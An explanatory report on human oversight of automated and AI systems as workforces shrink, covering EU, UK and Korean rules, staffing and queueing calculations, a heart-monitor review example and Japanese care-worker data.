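# Human oversight of AI when the workforce shrinks and deployment grows

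## What human oversight of AI is and which rules require it

Human oversight of AI means that a person with authority checks, approves, corrects or stops what an automated system does. Lawmakers in Europe and Asia rely on it as a safeguard where software affects people's health, income or rights. For example, a caseworker confirms a benefit decision before the letter goes out, or a care worker checks the bed when its sensor raises an alarm. This work takes trained people's time, but in many ageing societies the workforce is shrinking while organisations are deploying more automated systems.

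A night worker in a care home may be responsible for dozens of residents, whom she monitors through sensors. If the home installs sensors in twenty more rooms without hiring anyone, she formally oversees those rooms too. With fewer workers and more systems, it is unclear who does the checking.

Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's public employment service used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three categories based on data such as age, education and work history. The category determined how much support each person got. Advisers supervised every classification and could overrule it, but they had excessive workloads, too little training and no clear guidance on when to step in. Some local managers also discouraged or forbade overrides. This account comes from *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025), a paper on human oversight by the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which enforces data protection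 rules within the EU's own institutions.

### Three forms of oversight and the staff time each takes

Human-in-the-loop oversight requires a person to approve each output before it takes effect, so staff time rises in proportion to output. If a system produces 1,000 decisions a day and a reviewer spends three minutes on each, the organisation needs 50 hours of review every day.

With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person monitors it and can step in, as the care-home worker does. The employer pays mostly for presence, since somebody has to be there whether or not anything happens. Staffing one post around the clock takes 168 hours a week, which is more than four full-time jobs even before sick leave and holidays. Connecting more rooms to the same screen doesn't add to those hours, so the arrangement appeals to employers who cannot find staff. But more rooms also mean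 more alarms for the worker to handle in the same night.

After-the-fact review means checking outputs once they have taken effect, by audit, sampling or appeal. A reviewer who samples 2% of those 1,000 daily decisions, at the same three minutes each, needs an hour a day. However, any harm may already have happened by then, and the EDPS adds that errors can go unnoticed in cases that are not sampled. Appeals are harder to plan for than sampling because the hours needed depend on how many people complain.

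The European Commission's expert group on AI extended "in the loop" to cover human intervention at every stage of a system's life, and added a "human in command" who decides whether and when to use the system at all, according to Pinsent Masons' summary in *What meaningful human oversight of AI should look like*. The law firm also says that the less oversight people can exercise over a system, the more testing and governance it needs, a trade-off that matters for staffing.

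### When oversight is meaningful

Oversight is meaningful when the reviewer is not just present but has the time, information, skill and authority to change the outcome. The EDPS paper describes a case where each condition was missing. Many doctors who used IBM's Watson for Oncology, a system that recommended cancer treatments, lacked the time to challenge its advice. The Polish advisers could not easily tell from the screen whether a classification fitted the client. In the Basque Country, judges and police officers often had too little training to interpret the scores from a tool that rates the risk of partner violence. When England's exams regulator standardised grades by algorithm in 2020, its external advisory group had no power to change how the algorithm was applied.

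The EDPS uses a different list of conditions, taken from Sterz and colleagues, who call for a means of intervening, access to relevant information, agency (the real ability to overrule) and "fitting intentions", meaning that the reviewer is actually trying to reduce risk. The list does not include time as a separate item, though it should, and the EDPS treats time as a duty of the organisation. The EDPS's example of intentions gone wrong is Robodebt, the Australian scheme that raised debts against welfare recipients by matching income data. Many employees processed notices without proper review because their targets rewarded volume. Those targets also limited the time for each review, which good intentions would not have changed.

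Outsiders find it hard to tell whether the conditions hold. An external audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, found that police officers followed its recommendation in 95% of cases. It is impossible to tell from that figure alone whether the tool is good or the officers showed automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated suggestion instead of checking it oneself.

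### The EU AI Act

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, requires human oversight of "high-risk" systems. Article 14 applies to providers, who develop the systems, and Article 26 applies to deployers, who use them.

The current text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. These people must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, interpret its output correctly, stay alert to automation bias, disregard or reverse a result, and stop the system safely. The oversight measures must match the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. For most systems, the article does not require a person to approve each output, so a provider can plan for a human on the loop.

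Deployers must assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support", according to the European Commission's *Article 26* page. They must also monitor the system, suspend it when they have reason to think it presents a risk of the kind the Act defines, and keep its logs for at least six months, which allows some later review.

Articles 14 and 26 cover three of the four conditions (information, skill and authority), but neither mentions time. A reviewer can have all the competence, training and authority that Article 26 requires and still get only eight seconds per case. The closest either article comes to addressing time is the phrase "necessary support", which a regulator could read as including enough colleagues. However, Article 26(3) preserves the deployer's freedom to organise its own resources when it carries out the provider's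 oversight measures. A provider could set a maximum caseload in its instructions for use, which deployers have to follow, but Article 14 does not require it to, and Article 26(3) leaves it open to dispute whether such a limit would be binding.

The Act sets a minimum number of reviewers in one case, remote biometric identification, which is software that recognises people at a distance. Nobody may act on a match from such a system until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. This puts two humans in the loop for every match, so the demand for reviewers grows with the number of matches. The drafters softened the requirement in *Recital 73*, one of the explanatory notes that precede the Act's articles. According to the recital, the check should not cause unnecessary burden or delay, the two people may include the system's operator, and it can be enough for the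 system to log their verifications automatically. The requirement also does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. It specifies how many people must check a match but not how thoroughly, so two people who each glance at it for a second count as two verifications.

None of these duties bind anyone yet. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) explains that the AI Omnibus, an amending regulation, entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed the high-risk duties. Stand-alone systems in areas such as employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement now have until 2 December 2027. AI built into products such as machinery, toys and lifts has until 2 August 2028, according to CADE's *AI Omnibus enters into force across the European Union*. Organisations could use the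 delay to recruit and train reviewers. At present, teams asked to document their oversight tend to point to an organisational chart and assume that it is enough, according to *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, published by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

### The GDPR and token involvement

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, already gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Hogan Lovells' *Dutch DPA draft guidelines on the right to explanation in ADM* lists three exceptions: the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, the law permits it, or the person has given explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, people can still ask for human intervention, give their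 own view and contest the decision.

An organisation can therefore comply in two ways. It can involve a person in every decision, so that none is solely automated, or it can automate fully under one of the exceptions and staff only the cases that people contest. It may be tempted to claim the first while an employee just clicks "approve" all day, without spending the staff time that either option requires.

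In July 2025 the Dutch data protection authority published guidance on meaningful human intervention. Under it, human assessors must consider all relevant factors, including those the algorithm did not take into account (Digital Policy Alert, *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention*, 2025). An employee hampered by time constraints or an unclear system may reach a different decision, according to the summary in Privacy-Web's *Betere besluitvorming met AI*.

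Britain kept the GDPR after leaving the EU and has since loosened this part of it. New Articles 22A to 22D replaced Article 22 on 5 February 2026, and Erskine-Fox, in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, describes the change as a move from a general prohibition with narrow exceptions to a more permissive framework built on safeguards. The line between automated and human decisions still depends on whether there was "meaningful human involvement". The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the British regulator, put a draft interpretation out for consultation on 31 March 2026 in ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026). Burges Salmon's *Automated decision-making*, a law firm's summary, lists what the draft expects of the decision-maker:

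- to review the decision while it can still change, before anyone applies it to a person;
- to have the power to alter the outcome;
- to have enough training to understand the system's logic, limits and risks;
- to take into account the relevant data and factors.

This comes close to the four conditions of meaningful oversight, except that the draft test specifies when the review must happen but not how long it should take. The test also applies to each decision, so an organisation that checks one case in a hundred has not involved a human in the other ninety-nine. The ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) for the same draft cites evidence that organisations implement meaningful human involvement inconsistently.

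The EU may loosen its own rule. AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, reports with some alarm that the Commission wants to move away from the general ban and make automated decisions easier. An early compromise text among the member states appeared to drop the change to Article 22, according to *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups. The member states settled their negotiating position on 21 October 2026. Negotiations with the Parliament can start only once it has its own position, which should be in February 2027, according to *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026). A looser rule would move human review from before the decision to after it, which would reduce the staff hours the law requires. Whether people would get the same protection depends on how many know they can complain.

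### Complaints on platforms, and a Korean law

The EU's Digital Services Act, which governs online platforms, already works this way. A platform may let software remove a post without human involvement. If the user complains, Article 20(6) requires the platform to decide the complaint under the supervision of appropriately qualified staff, and not solely by automated means. The number of staff needed therefore depends on the number of complaints, which is a small fraction of the number of posts that software screens. "Under the supervision of" is also looser than "by", and leaves room for software to draft the answer and for one employee to oversee many answers.

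South Korea, one of the fastest-ageing countries in the world, has had its AI Basic Act in force since January 2026. Article 34 requires businesses that offer "high-impact" AI, in fields such as health care, hiring and loan screening, to provide for human management and supervision, have a risk-management plan and take measures to protect users. It does not specify whether the human must be in the loop or on the loop.

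### What the texts leave out

The table compares the rules by the form of oversight they require, the conditions they name and any figure they set.

| Rule | Form of oversight | Conditions named | Figure set |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 14 | In or on the loop, according to risk | Information, authority | Two people per match, for remote biometric identification only |
| AI Act, Article 26 | Follows the provider's measures | Skill, authority, "support" | None |
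| GDPR, Article 22 | In the loop, or intervention on request | None in detail | None |
| British draft test | In the loop | Information, skill, authority | None |
| Digital Services Act, Article 20(6) | After the fact, on complaint | Skill | None |
| Korean AI Basic Act, Article 34 | Left open | None in detail | None |

No rule in the table caps the number of cases per reviewer or sets a minimum review time. An employer can halve the minutes per case, or double the caseload when a colleague retires, without breaking a numerical limit. A regulator who objects has to show, organisation by organisation, that the remaining reviewers lacked competence or support, or that their involvement had become token. Lawmakers do set staffing numbers in other fields. Japan's care staffing standard, for example, fixes a ratio of staff to residents.

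A fair argument for leaving a minimum review time out of the law is that a single figure for all systems would be too long for easy checks or too short for hard ones. The EDPS observes that someone can confirm very quickly that a photograph shows a person driving, but needs longer to judge whether it shows an offence. The argument is much weaker against a separate minimum for each kind of review, which is the direction that proposals for numerical limits take.

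### The EDPS on time and workload

The EDPS disclaims any legal interpretation, so its paper is not binding, but it covers time and workload more fully than the statutes do. It advises organisations to give reviewers "appropriate and sufficient time" and to arrange their duties to prevent cognitive overload. Organisations usually buy automated systems to decide faster, and a reviewer who has to keep up with the machine will tend to accept its output. The paper cites Cummings's work on aviation, which found that time pressure can make automation bias worse. The EDPS says auditors should check whether operators have the time and information to intervene and whether they risk alert fatigue. When a controller misses a critical alert, investigators should ask why the system allowed "an unmanaged alert burden" before they blame the controller.

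Most of the remedies in the paper take staff time, which is a problem for an employer short of staff. The "four-eyes principle" puts a second person on each critical decision. Awareness checkpoints, such as the fictional threats that airport scanners insert among real bags to keep screeners alert, take attention from the real work. Reviewers save no time on a case if they record their own judgment before seeing the machine's, and training takes them away from cases. Sampling is the only method in the paper that clearly saves labour, and the EDPS qualifies it the most, asking for representative samples and closer scrutiny of high-risk or low-confidence cases.

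The paper gives no figure for cases per reviewer or minutes per case. It calls for standard metrics to assess how well human oversight performs, but an organisation currently has to work out for itself how many reviewers its system needs.

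## How to calculate the number of reviewers a system needs

An organisation can estimate how many reviewers it needs from the number of decisions its system produces and the time a proper check takes. In the earlier example, checking 1,000 decisions a day at three minutes each takes 50 hours. A reviewer on an eight-hour shift can't spend all of it checking, because cases arrive unevenly and other duties interrupt. If she spends 75% of the shift on cases, which is six hours, the organisation needs 50 ÷ 6, or a little over eight reviewers a day.

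### The staffing equation

Written out for any system, the calculation is:

> Reviewers needed per day = (decisions per day × share reviewed × review time) ÷ (hours on shift × planned utilisation)

The numerator is the hours of review the system requires per day, and the denominator is the hours one reviewer can supply. Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, expresses the same limit as an inequality, in which the number of items times the review time per item must not exceed the available reviewer time. Naito calls the available time divided by the required time the coverage ratio. If the organisation above has only five reviewers, they supply 30 of the 50 hours and the ratio is 0.6. Either four in ten cases go unchecked, or each case gets less than two minutes of review instead of three.

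**Decisions per day** is the number of outputs each day that could need a check. It may be much higher than the number of people affected, because one patient with a sensor can generate several alerts a day.

**Share reviewed** is 100% when a human is in the loop. Otherwise it is a choice, and it can be tiny. According to *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026), automated monitors at the AI company Anthropic flag roughly 100,000 transcripts of AI activity a week, and staff review about 50 of them. If each review took ten minutes, those 50 would take one person about eight hours. Reviewing every flagged transcript would take nearly 16,700 hours a week, or more than 550 people with 30 review hours each. Reviewing the unflagged transcripts, which are the vast majority, would require even more people.

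**Review time** should include the time spent correcting errors that reviewers miss the first time. *Queue & AI* (Bartolucci and Vivo, 2026) gives an example in which a reviewer spends 0.5 hours checking each AI draft, but 15% of drafts contain an error that the reviewer misses and the same team later has to correct. With corrections included, the average draft takes 0.85 hours of human time. A manager who timed only the initial check would hire about 40% too few people.

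**Hours on shift** multiplied by **planned utilisation** gives the hours of actual review. Utilisation close to 100% causes long delays, as explained below, but employers short of staff may want to set it that high.

### From people on duty to people on the payroll

The equation gives the number of reviewers on duty on one day. The number of employees must be higher because people take leave, fall ill and go on training courses. Suppose a full-time employee has 260 working days a year and loses 50 of them to holidays, sickness and training, leaving 210. A service that runs every day of the year then needs 365 ÷ 210, or about 1.7 employees, for each reviewer on duty. A post staffed around the clock in three shifts needs 3 × 365 ÷ 210, or about 5.2 employees. These allowances are illustrative, and an employer should use its own. Health services already plan in a similar way. The World Health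 Organization's *Workload Indicators of Staffing Need (WISN) User Manual, 2nd edition* starts from a standard time for each activity.

A system with a human on the loop also needs a minimum number of reviewers, whatever the workload. *Efficiency of Obstetric Services in Germany* models maternity units that must stay open day and night. In the quieter units, faster work saved no staff because the hospital already had the fewest people it needed to keep the service running. The manager of a care home with night-time sensors should likewise calculate how many staff the workload requires and how many are needed for minimum cover, then use the larger number.

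### A worked example with heart monitors

Implantable heart monitors sit under the skin, record the heart's rhythm and send a recording to a clinic when they detect a possible abnormality. Many of these detections are false, so somebody has to check the recordings. Bisignani, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *Implantable cardiac monitors*, analysed recordings from 368 patients, whose devices sent an average of 0.40 recordings per patient per day. Nine reviewers in five hospitals also logged how long the work took. They reviewed an average of 105 recordings an hour, or one every 34 seconds.

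A clinic with 10,000 such patients would receive 4,000 recordings a day. At 105 recordings an hour, one reviewer would need 38 hours to review them. If each reviewer spends six hours of a shift reviewing, the clinic needs about six reviewers a day. In the table, only one condition changes at a time.

| Condition | Term that changes | Reviewers per day |
|---|---|---|
| Average pace, 105 recordings an hour | None (baseline) | About 6 |
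| Slowest hospital, 27 an hour | Review time | About 25 |
| Fastest hospital, 150 an hour | Review time | About 4 |
| AI filter removes 43% of recordings | Share reviewed | About 4 |
| All patients have the monitor because of fainting, 0.58 recordings a day | Decisions per day | About 9 |
| Five review hours per shift instead of six | Hours on shift or utilisation | About 8 |

The figure of 25 is based on very little data, since the slowest hospital contributed one physician who read 40 recordings in an hour and a half. The second-slowest also contributed a single physician, while the reviewers at the three faster hospitals were nurses and technicians. The difference in speed may have more to do with profession than with the hospital. If so, a rule that only doctors may review these recordings could raise the staffing need several times.

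The filter is software that labels some recordings as probably false so that reviewers can skip them. Bisignani and colleagues calculated that it cuts the daily work for 100 patients from 23 to 13.1 minutes, assuming that reviewers ignore everything it rejects and read the rest at the same speed. But the remaining recordings may be harder to read. The filter also rejected an estimated 2.6% of true arrhythmias. This affected 15 patients in the test sample, but for 12 of them the filter let through another recording of the same problem earlier or within three days. Biotronik, which makes the device, had staff among the authors.

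Results can be less impressive in routine use. *Use of an Artificial Intelligence Algorithm to Increase Productivity* (Alexander, Robertson et al., 2026) compared the alerts from 445 patients in Scotland in the year before and the year after their hospitals switched on another company's filter. Staff saw 41% fewer alerts in the second year, down from 4,261 to 2,509, but the filter removed only 29% of that year's alerts. The rest of the fall came from devices sending fewer alerts. In addition, 7% of patients generated more than 90% of the alerts, so a clinic could reduce its workload considerably by checking the settings of a few devices, which lowers the number of decisions rather than the share reviewed.

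A bigger uncertainty is what counts as review. For *Clinic Time Required for Remote and In-Person Management of Patients* (2021), Seiler, Biundo and colleagues had observers with stopwatches follow staff at 11 clinics. They counted every task connected with a transmission, including documentation, scheduling and billing, and found that the work took 6.7 to 8.4 hours per patient per year. Bisignani and colleagues estimate 83 minutes without the filter and argue that Seiler's estimate is far too high for their system. Their figure leaves out the time spent contacting patients when a recording shows something serious. Seiler's team included staff of Medtronic, a competing manufacturer, so neither estimate is independent of the industry.

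At Seiler's rates, the clinic with 10,000 patients would need between 31 and 38 people a day instead of six. The right number for oversight is probably between these two estimates. It should exclude time spent on billing but include time spent phoning patients, because a reviewer who spots a dangerous rhythm needs time to act on it.

Professional guidance also supports a number higher than six. The international heart rhythm societies recommend at least 3.0 full-time staff per 1,000 remotely monitored patients (Varma, 2023, *Highlights from the 2023 HRS/EHRA/APHRS/LAHRS expert consensus statement on practical management*). That is 30 full-time staff for 10,000 patients, whereas keeping six reviewers on duty every day takes about 11. The recommendation includes administrative staff, covers all kinds of implanted heart devices, and is based more on experience than on formal studies. *Strategies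 to enhance remote monitoring adherence among patients* found that clinics for American veterans had 5.5 full-time staff per 1,000 patients where patients kept up their monitoring well and 1.9 where they did so poorly. Better-run clinics may have bigger budgets, so this doesn't prove that staffing made the difference.

### Why reviewers can't be busy all the time

A planned utilisation of 75% leaves reviewers time to handle cases that arrive irregularly, though an employer who can't recruit may see the other 25% as waste. A reviewer with nothing to do at ten o'clock can't save that time for three o'clock, when six cases arrive together. A team whose hours only just match the average workload falls behind in every busy spell and has no spare time afterwards to catch up.

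Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, gives the size of the delay. Its simplest model, known as M/M/1, has one reviewer, cases that arrive at random, and review times that are mostly short but occasionally long. The average time before the reviewer starts on a case is:

> Average wait = review time × utilisation ÷ (1 − utilisation)

At 50% utilisation, a case waits as long as one review takes. At 90%, it waits nine times as long, and the wait grows without limit as utilisation approaches 100%.

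When several reviewers share one queue, a case waits only if all of them are busy. The Erlang C formula, named after a Danish engineer who studied telephone exchanges, gives the probability of that. Let *n* be the number of reviewers, *u* their utilisation, and *a* = *n* × *u* the workload expressed in fully occupied reviewers. In the form used by van Leeuwaarden, Mathijsen and Zwart (2017), in *Economies-of-scale in resource sharing systems*, the formula is:

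> C = (aⁿ/n!) ÷ [(1 − u) × (1 + a + a²/2! + … + aⁿ⁻¹/(n − 1)!) + aⁿ/n!]
>
> Average wait = C × review time ÷ (n × (1 − u))

The table applies both models to cases that take ten minutes each on average.

| Utilisation | Average wait, one reviewer | Average wait, ten reviewers sharing a queue |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 23 minutes | Under 1 minute |
| 85% | 57 minutes | 3.5 minutes |
| 95% | 3 hours 10 minutes | 17 minutes |
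| 99% | 16 hours 30 minutes | 1 hour 36 minutes |

These are long-run averages. A reviewer at 99% could work for months before the queue reached its full length, so the manager may not notice the problem at first. If cases come in bursts, the waits are longer than the table shows.

A small loss of staff can therefore cause a large delay. Suppose 51 cases arrive every hour, enough to keep eight and a half reviewers busy full-time. With twelve reviewers, the average wait is about half a minute. With eleven it is a little over one minute, with ten 3.5 minutes, and with nine 16 minutes. Eight reviewers can finish only 48 cases an hour, so the backlog grows by three every hour. A manager who saw hardly any effect on waiting times when the team went from twelve reviewers to ten could easily conclude, wrongly, that it can spare two more.

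The table also shows why it helps to pool reviewers. At 85% utilisation, cases wait an average of 57 minutes when ten reviewers have separate queues, but 3.5 minutes when they share one, because with separate queues a reviewer can sit idle while cases pile up for a colleague. Larger pools can also run closer to full utilisation. Van Leeuwaarden and colleagues explain the square-root staffing rule, under which the spare capacity a team needs grows only with the square root of its workload. A workload that would fully occupy 8.5 reviewers needs about 1.5 more, or 18% extra, while one that would occupy 100 needs only about five more.

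Pooling only works if the reviewers can do each other's cases. Ten moderators who each read a different language have ten separate queues, even if they are on the same team. Bartolucci and Vivo similarly argue that the limit is often a small group of senior experts who take the difficult cases, rather than the total headcount.

The slack time a team needs also depends on how long a case can safely wait. The guidance that Varma summarises allows one business day to respond to the most urgent alerts from heart devices, so a clinic can let recordings accumulate for a few hours and work through them in order. A night worker in a care home can't leave a fall alert waiting that way.

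### What a manager can do when the numbers don't balance

Suppose the heart-monitor clinic loses two of its six daily reviewers and can't replace them. The remaining four supply 24 hours of review, but the recordings need 38. The manager can:

- cut review time from 34 to about 22 seconds per recording;
- cut the share reviewed to 63% of recordings;
- let the queue grow by nearly 1,500 recordings a day, or about 44,000 in a month;
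- deploy less, by limiting the service to 6,300 patients.

In practice organisations combine these adjustments. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company whose technology chief set a target in June 2025 to double the number of code changes per engineer with the help of AI. By April 2026 the number of changes had grown to 3.1 times its earlier level, but the number of people reviewing them had grown to only 1.5 times. The company let the share of changes with any human review fall from 89% to 68% and had software review most of them. Changes labelled as written by AI also took about 20% longer than comparable changes to go from first human review to completion. These two adjustments didn't close the gap, and review also became shallower. The share of changes on which a human reviewer wrote a comment fell from 39% to 21%, and the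 typical reviewer approved about twice as many changes without comment as before.

An organisation can reasonably review a smaller share of cases if it skips the ones that matter least. In the projects covered by *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026), 69% of AI-written changes to tests were accepted without review, compared with 25% of AI-written bug fixes. But software can also make the choice automatically. *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* (2026) describes a system that passes a case to a person when it is uncertain. When reviewers reach their limit, the system raises its permitted error rate so that fewer cases reach them. The number of staff on duty then partly determines how uncertain the system must be before a person sees a case, and someone affected by the decision has no way of knowing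 this.

Buying software to speed up review may not help as much as managers expect. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) surveyed developers and found that those who used AI for code review did not report less difficulty keeping up. This is only a correlation, and teams that were already struggling may have been the most eager to adopt AI.

Deploying less is the only one of the four options that preserves the depth, coverage and speed of review, but it means turning away patients or customers, and some institutions don't control their intake. A hospital can decide how many monitors to implant, but a patent office has to accept what people file. Naito reports that applications to the Japan Patent Office reached 82,188 in December 2025, about 2.7 times the previous month. The trade press linked the surge to AI-assisted drafting. For institutions like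 this, Naito proposes capping the total load admitted for review, measured by countable features such as the number of claims and pages. Submissions above the cap would have to wait. The proposal is theoretical, and waiting can harm applicants with urgent cases.

### Why shorter reviews are hard to notice

A growing queue leads to complaints and missed deadlines. If reviewers check a smaller share of cases, an auditor can count the ones with no reviewer's name on them. If a clinic accepts fewer patients, the people it turns away notice. Shorter reviews are harder to detect, because the records still show a qualified person's approval on every case and usually nobody has logged how long each review took.

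The dispute over the American health insurer Cigna shows how much labour can disappear in this way. In 2023 the news organisation ProPublica reported that Cigna's doctors had denied more than 300,000 payment requests in two months with the help of an algorithm, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each (NFP, *Court Allows Lawsuit Over AI Use in Benefit Denials to Proceed*, 2025). Reviewing 300,000 requests takes 100 hours at that speed, but would take 15,000 hours at three minutes each. A Cigna spokesperson told Becker's that the press had "grossly mischaracterized" a simple tool for speeding up payments to doctors (*Cigna sued following ProPublica report on unreviewed batches of denied claims*). A federal court allowed a class action to go ahead in March 2025, but a ruling at that stage does not decide who is right, as Courthouse News points out.

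Review coverage can rise even as reviewers pay less attention. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* found that the share of AI-written changes that nobody reviewed fell from over 50% to about 12% by February 2026, slightly below the rate for changes written by people. This suggests that more AI output doesn't always mean less checking. However, *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that reviewers in open-source AI projects were writing fewer comments per thousand lines of code, whether or not AI had written the code. Attention has probably declined, but this isn't certain, because the two papers studied different projects and a reviewer can read carefully without commenting.

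Reviewers may check less when they are busy, even if nobody tells them to. In Bartolucci and Vivo's model, a minute spent on one draft delays every other draft in the queue, so a sensible reviewer in a busy period skips drafts she would otherwise have checked. In one of their examples, risky drafts become more common, which makes the queue longer, and the reviewer raises her threshold for checking a draft from an 11% chance of error to 33%.

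This result is theoretical, but some evidence supports the underlying effect. Naito cites research on patent examiners who were given less time per application when they were promoted. They searched less and granted more patents, and those patents were less likely to be valid. But *Does high workload reduce the quality of healthcare?* found no link between the number of patients on a given day and the length or quality of consultations in rural Senegal. Average patient numbers there were low, so staff could probably handle a busy day without rushing, which fits the queueing results.

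A manager can detect shorter reviews only by measuring them. The software company that He and colleagues studied officially measured success by the number of completed changes, which rose as review became shallower. The number of changes that engineers later had to undo stayed low, which showed no sudden drop in quality, but that measure misses many defects. Clinics that monitor heart devices have similar gaps in their data. *Current practices in managing patients with cardiac implantable electronic devices* (Allred, Seiler and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of staff in 44 countries, in which 42% of those who answered the question said their clinic had too few people. Only 29% said their clinic tracked its performance, and those clinics mostly counted patients, visits and transmissions. By such counts, a reviewer who halves the time she spends on each recording appears twice as productive.

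## Whether the workforce or deployment drives the ratio down

The reviewer-per-decision ratio is the number of qualified reviewers divided by the number of automated decisions in the same period. A care home with four night workers and 400 sensor alerts a night has one reviewer per 100 alerts. If two workers leave, or if all four stay but new sensors double the alerts, it has one per 200. Each worker has the same number of alerts to review in both cases, but the ratio fell in the first because the home lost staff and in the second because it added sensors faster than it could hire.

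Figures from Japan, which has aged further than almost any other country, mostly suggest that an ageing society is like the second home, though it might seem more like the first.

### How the two growth rates combine

Over one year, the ratio changes as follows:

> New ratio ÷ old ratio = (1 + growth of reviewers) ÷ (1 + growth of decisions)

When both rates are small, a subtraction comes close enough:

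> Growth of the ratio ≈ growth of reviewers − growth of decisions

The ratio of reviewers to decisions falls whenever the workforce declines and deployment rises. If reviewers fall by 1% and decisions rise by 5%, subtracting the growth rates gives a change of −6%, and the exact formula gives −5.7%. The ratio can also fall while the workforce is growing. At the software company that He and colleagues studied, the number of reviewers rose, but the number of code changes rose so much more that the ratio fell by about half.

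The remedy depends on whether the ratio is falling mainly because reviewers are leaving or because decisions are increasing. If the loss of reviewers accounts for most of the fall, an employer can reverse it by recruiting, raising pay or persuading people to retire later. If decisions are growing by 16% a year, the number of reviewers would have to double about every four and a half years to keep pace. Few employers can do that in any labour market, so most would have to deploy more slowly or review each decision less.

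### The working-age population shrinks slowly

Japan had 75.09 million people aged 15 to 64 in 2020. The official projection is 62.13 million for 2040 and 45.35 million for 2070, according to *介護テクノロジーに係る施策の動向について* (2026), slides on care technology from Japan's health ministry (厚生労働省). That is a 40% decline over fifty years, but only about 0.9% a year until 2040 and 1.0% a year afterwards.

South Korea, Italy, Germany and China also expect their working-age populations to shrink, at different rates. Even a country that lost half of its working-age population in thirty years would be losing 2.3% a year. Few organisations introducing AI would consider it fast if their use of it grew by 2.3% a year.

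A smaller working-age population doesn't always mean fewer workers. Total employment in Japan rose from 64.46 million in 2000 to 67.47 million in 2023 because more women and older people took jobs, even though the population aged 15 to 64 shrank throughout that period. This increase can't continue indefinitely, since only so many people in each group could still start work.

### Japan's care workers

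The number of care workers is a better guide than national employment to how many people can answer a sensor alarm at night, and it has changed very differently. Japan had 549,000 care workers in 2000, when it introduced long-term care insurance, and 2.126 million in 2023, according to 厚生労働省's *福祉人材確保専門委員会における議論の整理* (2025), the report of an expert committee on the care workforce. The number of care workers grew by about 6% a year, while the number of people certified as needing care or support grew more slowly, from 2.44 million to 7.05 million. The number of care workers per 100 such people therefore rose from 23 to 30.

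Japan's nursing care workforce shrank for the first time in 2023, by about 29,000 people, or 1.3%. The Japan News' *Nursing care workers in Japan fall to 2.13 million* (2025) reports a fall of 28,000, probably because of rounding. In KK Kyodo News' *「特集」ゲームチェンジの行方 介護問題の現状と課題 「介護」有事の到来* (2026), Yasuhiro Yuki, a professor of social welfare, writes that the number of workers rose by 487 in fiscal 2024, which is practically no change.

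A flat workforce is still a serious problem because the need for care keeps growing. The prefectures' estimates add up to a need for 2.40 million care workers in fiscal 2026 and 2.72 million in fiscal 2040. Reaching the 2040 total from the 2022 level would have taken about 32,000 additional workers a year. After two years without growth, it will now take about 37,000 a year, or annual growth of 1.5%.

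These figures are headcounts, and many care workers are part-time. 厚生労働省's *第９期介護保険事業計画に基づく介護職員の必要数（実人員と常勤換算従事者数）* also gives them in full-time equivalents. A full-time worker with a single post counts as one. For everyone else, the ministry divides each person's weekly hours, excluding overtime, by the full-time weekly hours at the same workplace, so two people who each work half the week count as one.

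| Fiscal year | Care workers (headcount) | Full-time equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 (actual) | 2.15 million | 1.63 million |
| 2026 (needed) | 2.40 million | 1.82 million |
| 2040 (needed) | 2.72 million | 2.06 million |

Oversight capacity is measured in hours, so the right-hand column matters more. The average care worker does 0.76 of a full-time job in all three rows, so the estimates for 2026 and 2040 assume the same mix of full-time and part-time staff as in 2022. That may be optimistic if employers fill vacancies with older people who want shorter hours. If the average fell to 0.70, Japan would need about 2.94 million care workers in 2040 to supply the same hours.

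Shiga (滋賀県), a prefecture in central Japan, forecasts in *介護人材の確保・定着・育成について* (2025) that the number of care workers it needs will rise from 21,300 in 2024 to 27,800 in 2040, while the number available will fall from 20,500 to 18,800. The shortage would grow by 8,200, from 800 to 9,000, with 6,500 of the increase due to rising need and 1,700 due to shrinking supply. The supply forecast may be too pessimistic, at least in the short run. The number of care workers in Shiga was still rising in 2023, when it reached 20,661, even though the national total fell that year.

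### Care workers and monitoring devices compared

Japanese care homes use monitoring devices such as bed sensors to alert staff when a resident may need help. The share of residential facilities with such devices rose from 30.0% in fiscal 2022 to 47.2% in fiscal 2025, according to the ministry's slides on care technology. The share grew by about 16% a year.

| Measure | Period | Average change per year |
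|---|---|---|
| Population aged 15 to 64 (projected) | 2020–2040 | −0.9% |
| Total employment | 2000–2023 | +0.2% |
| Care workers | 2000–2023 | +6.1% |
| Care workers | 2022–2023 | −1.3% |
| Care workers | 2023–2024 | 0.0% |
| Care workers, if Japan meets the need for 2040 | 2024–2040 | +1.5% |
| Residential facilities with monitoring devices | 2022–2025 | +16.3% |

Suppose alerts grow in line with the share of facilities that have devices. If the workforce shrank by 1.3% a year, as it did in its worst year, the number of care workers per alert would drop by about 15% a year, and deployment would still account for roughly 92% of that drop. The ratio would halve in 4.2 years, or about four months later if Japan lost no care workers.

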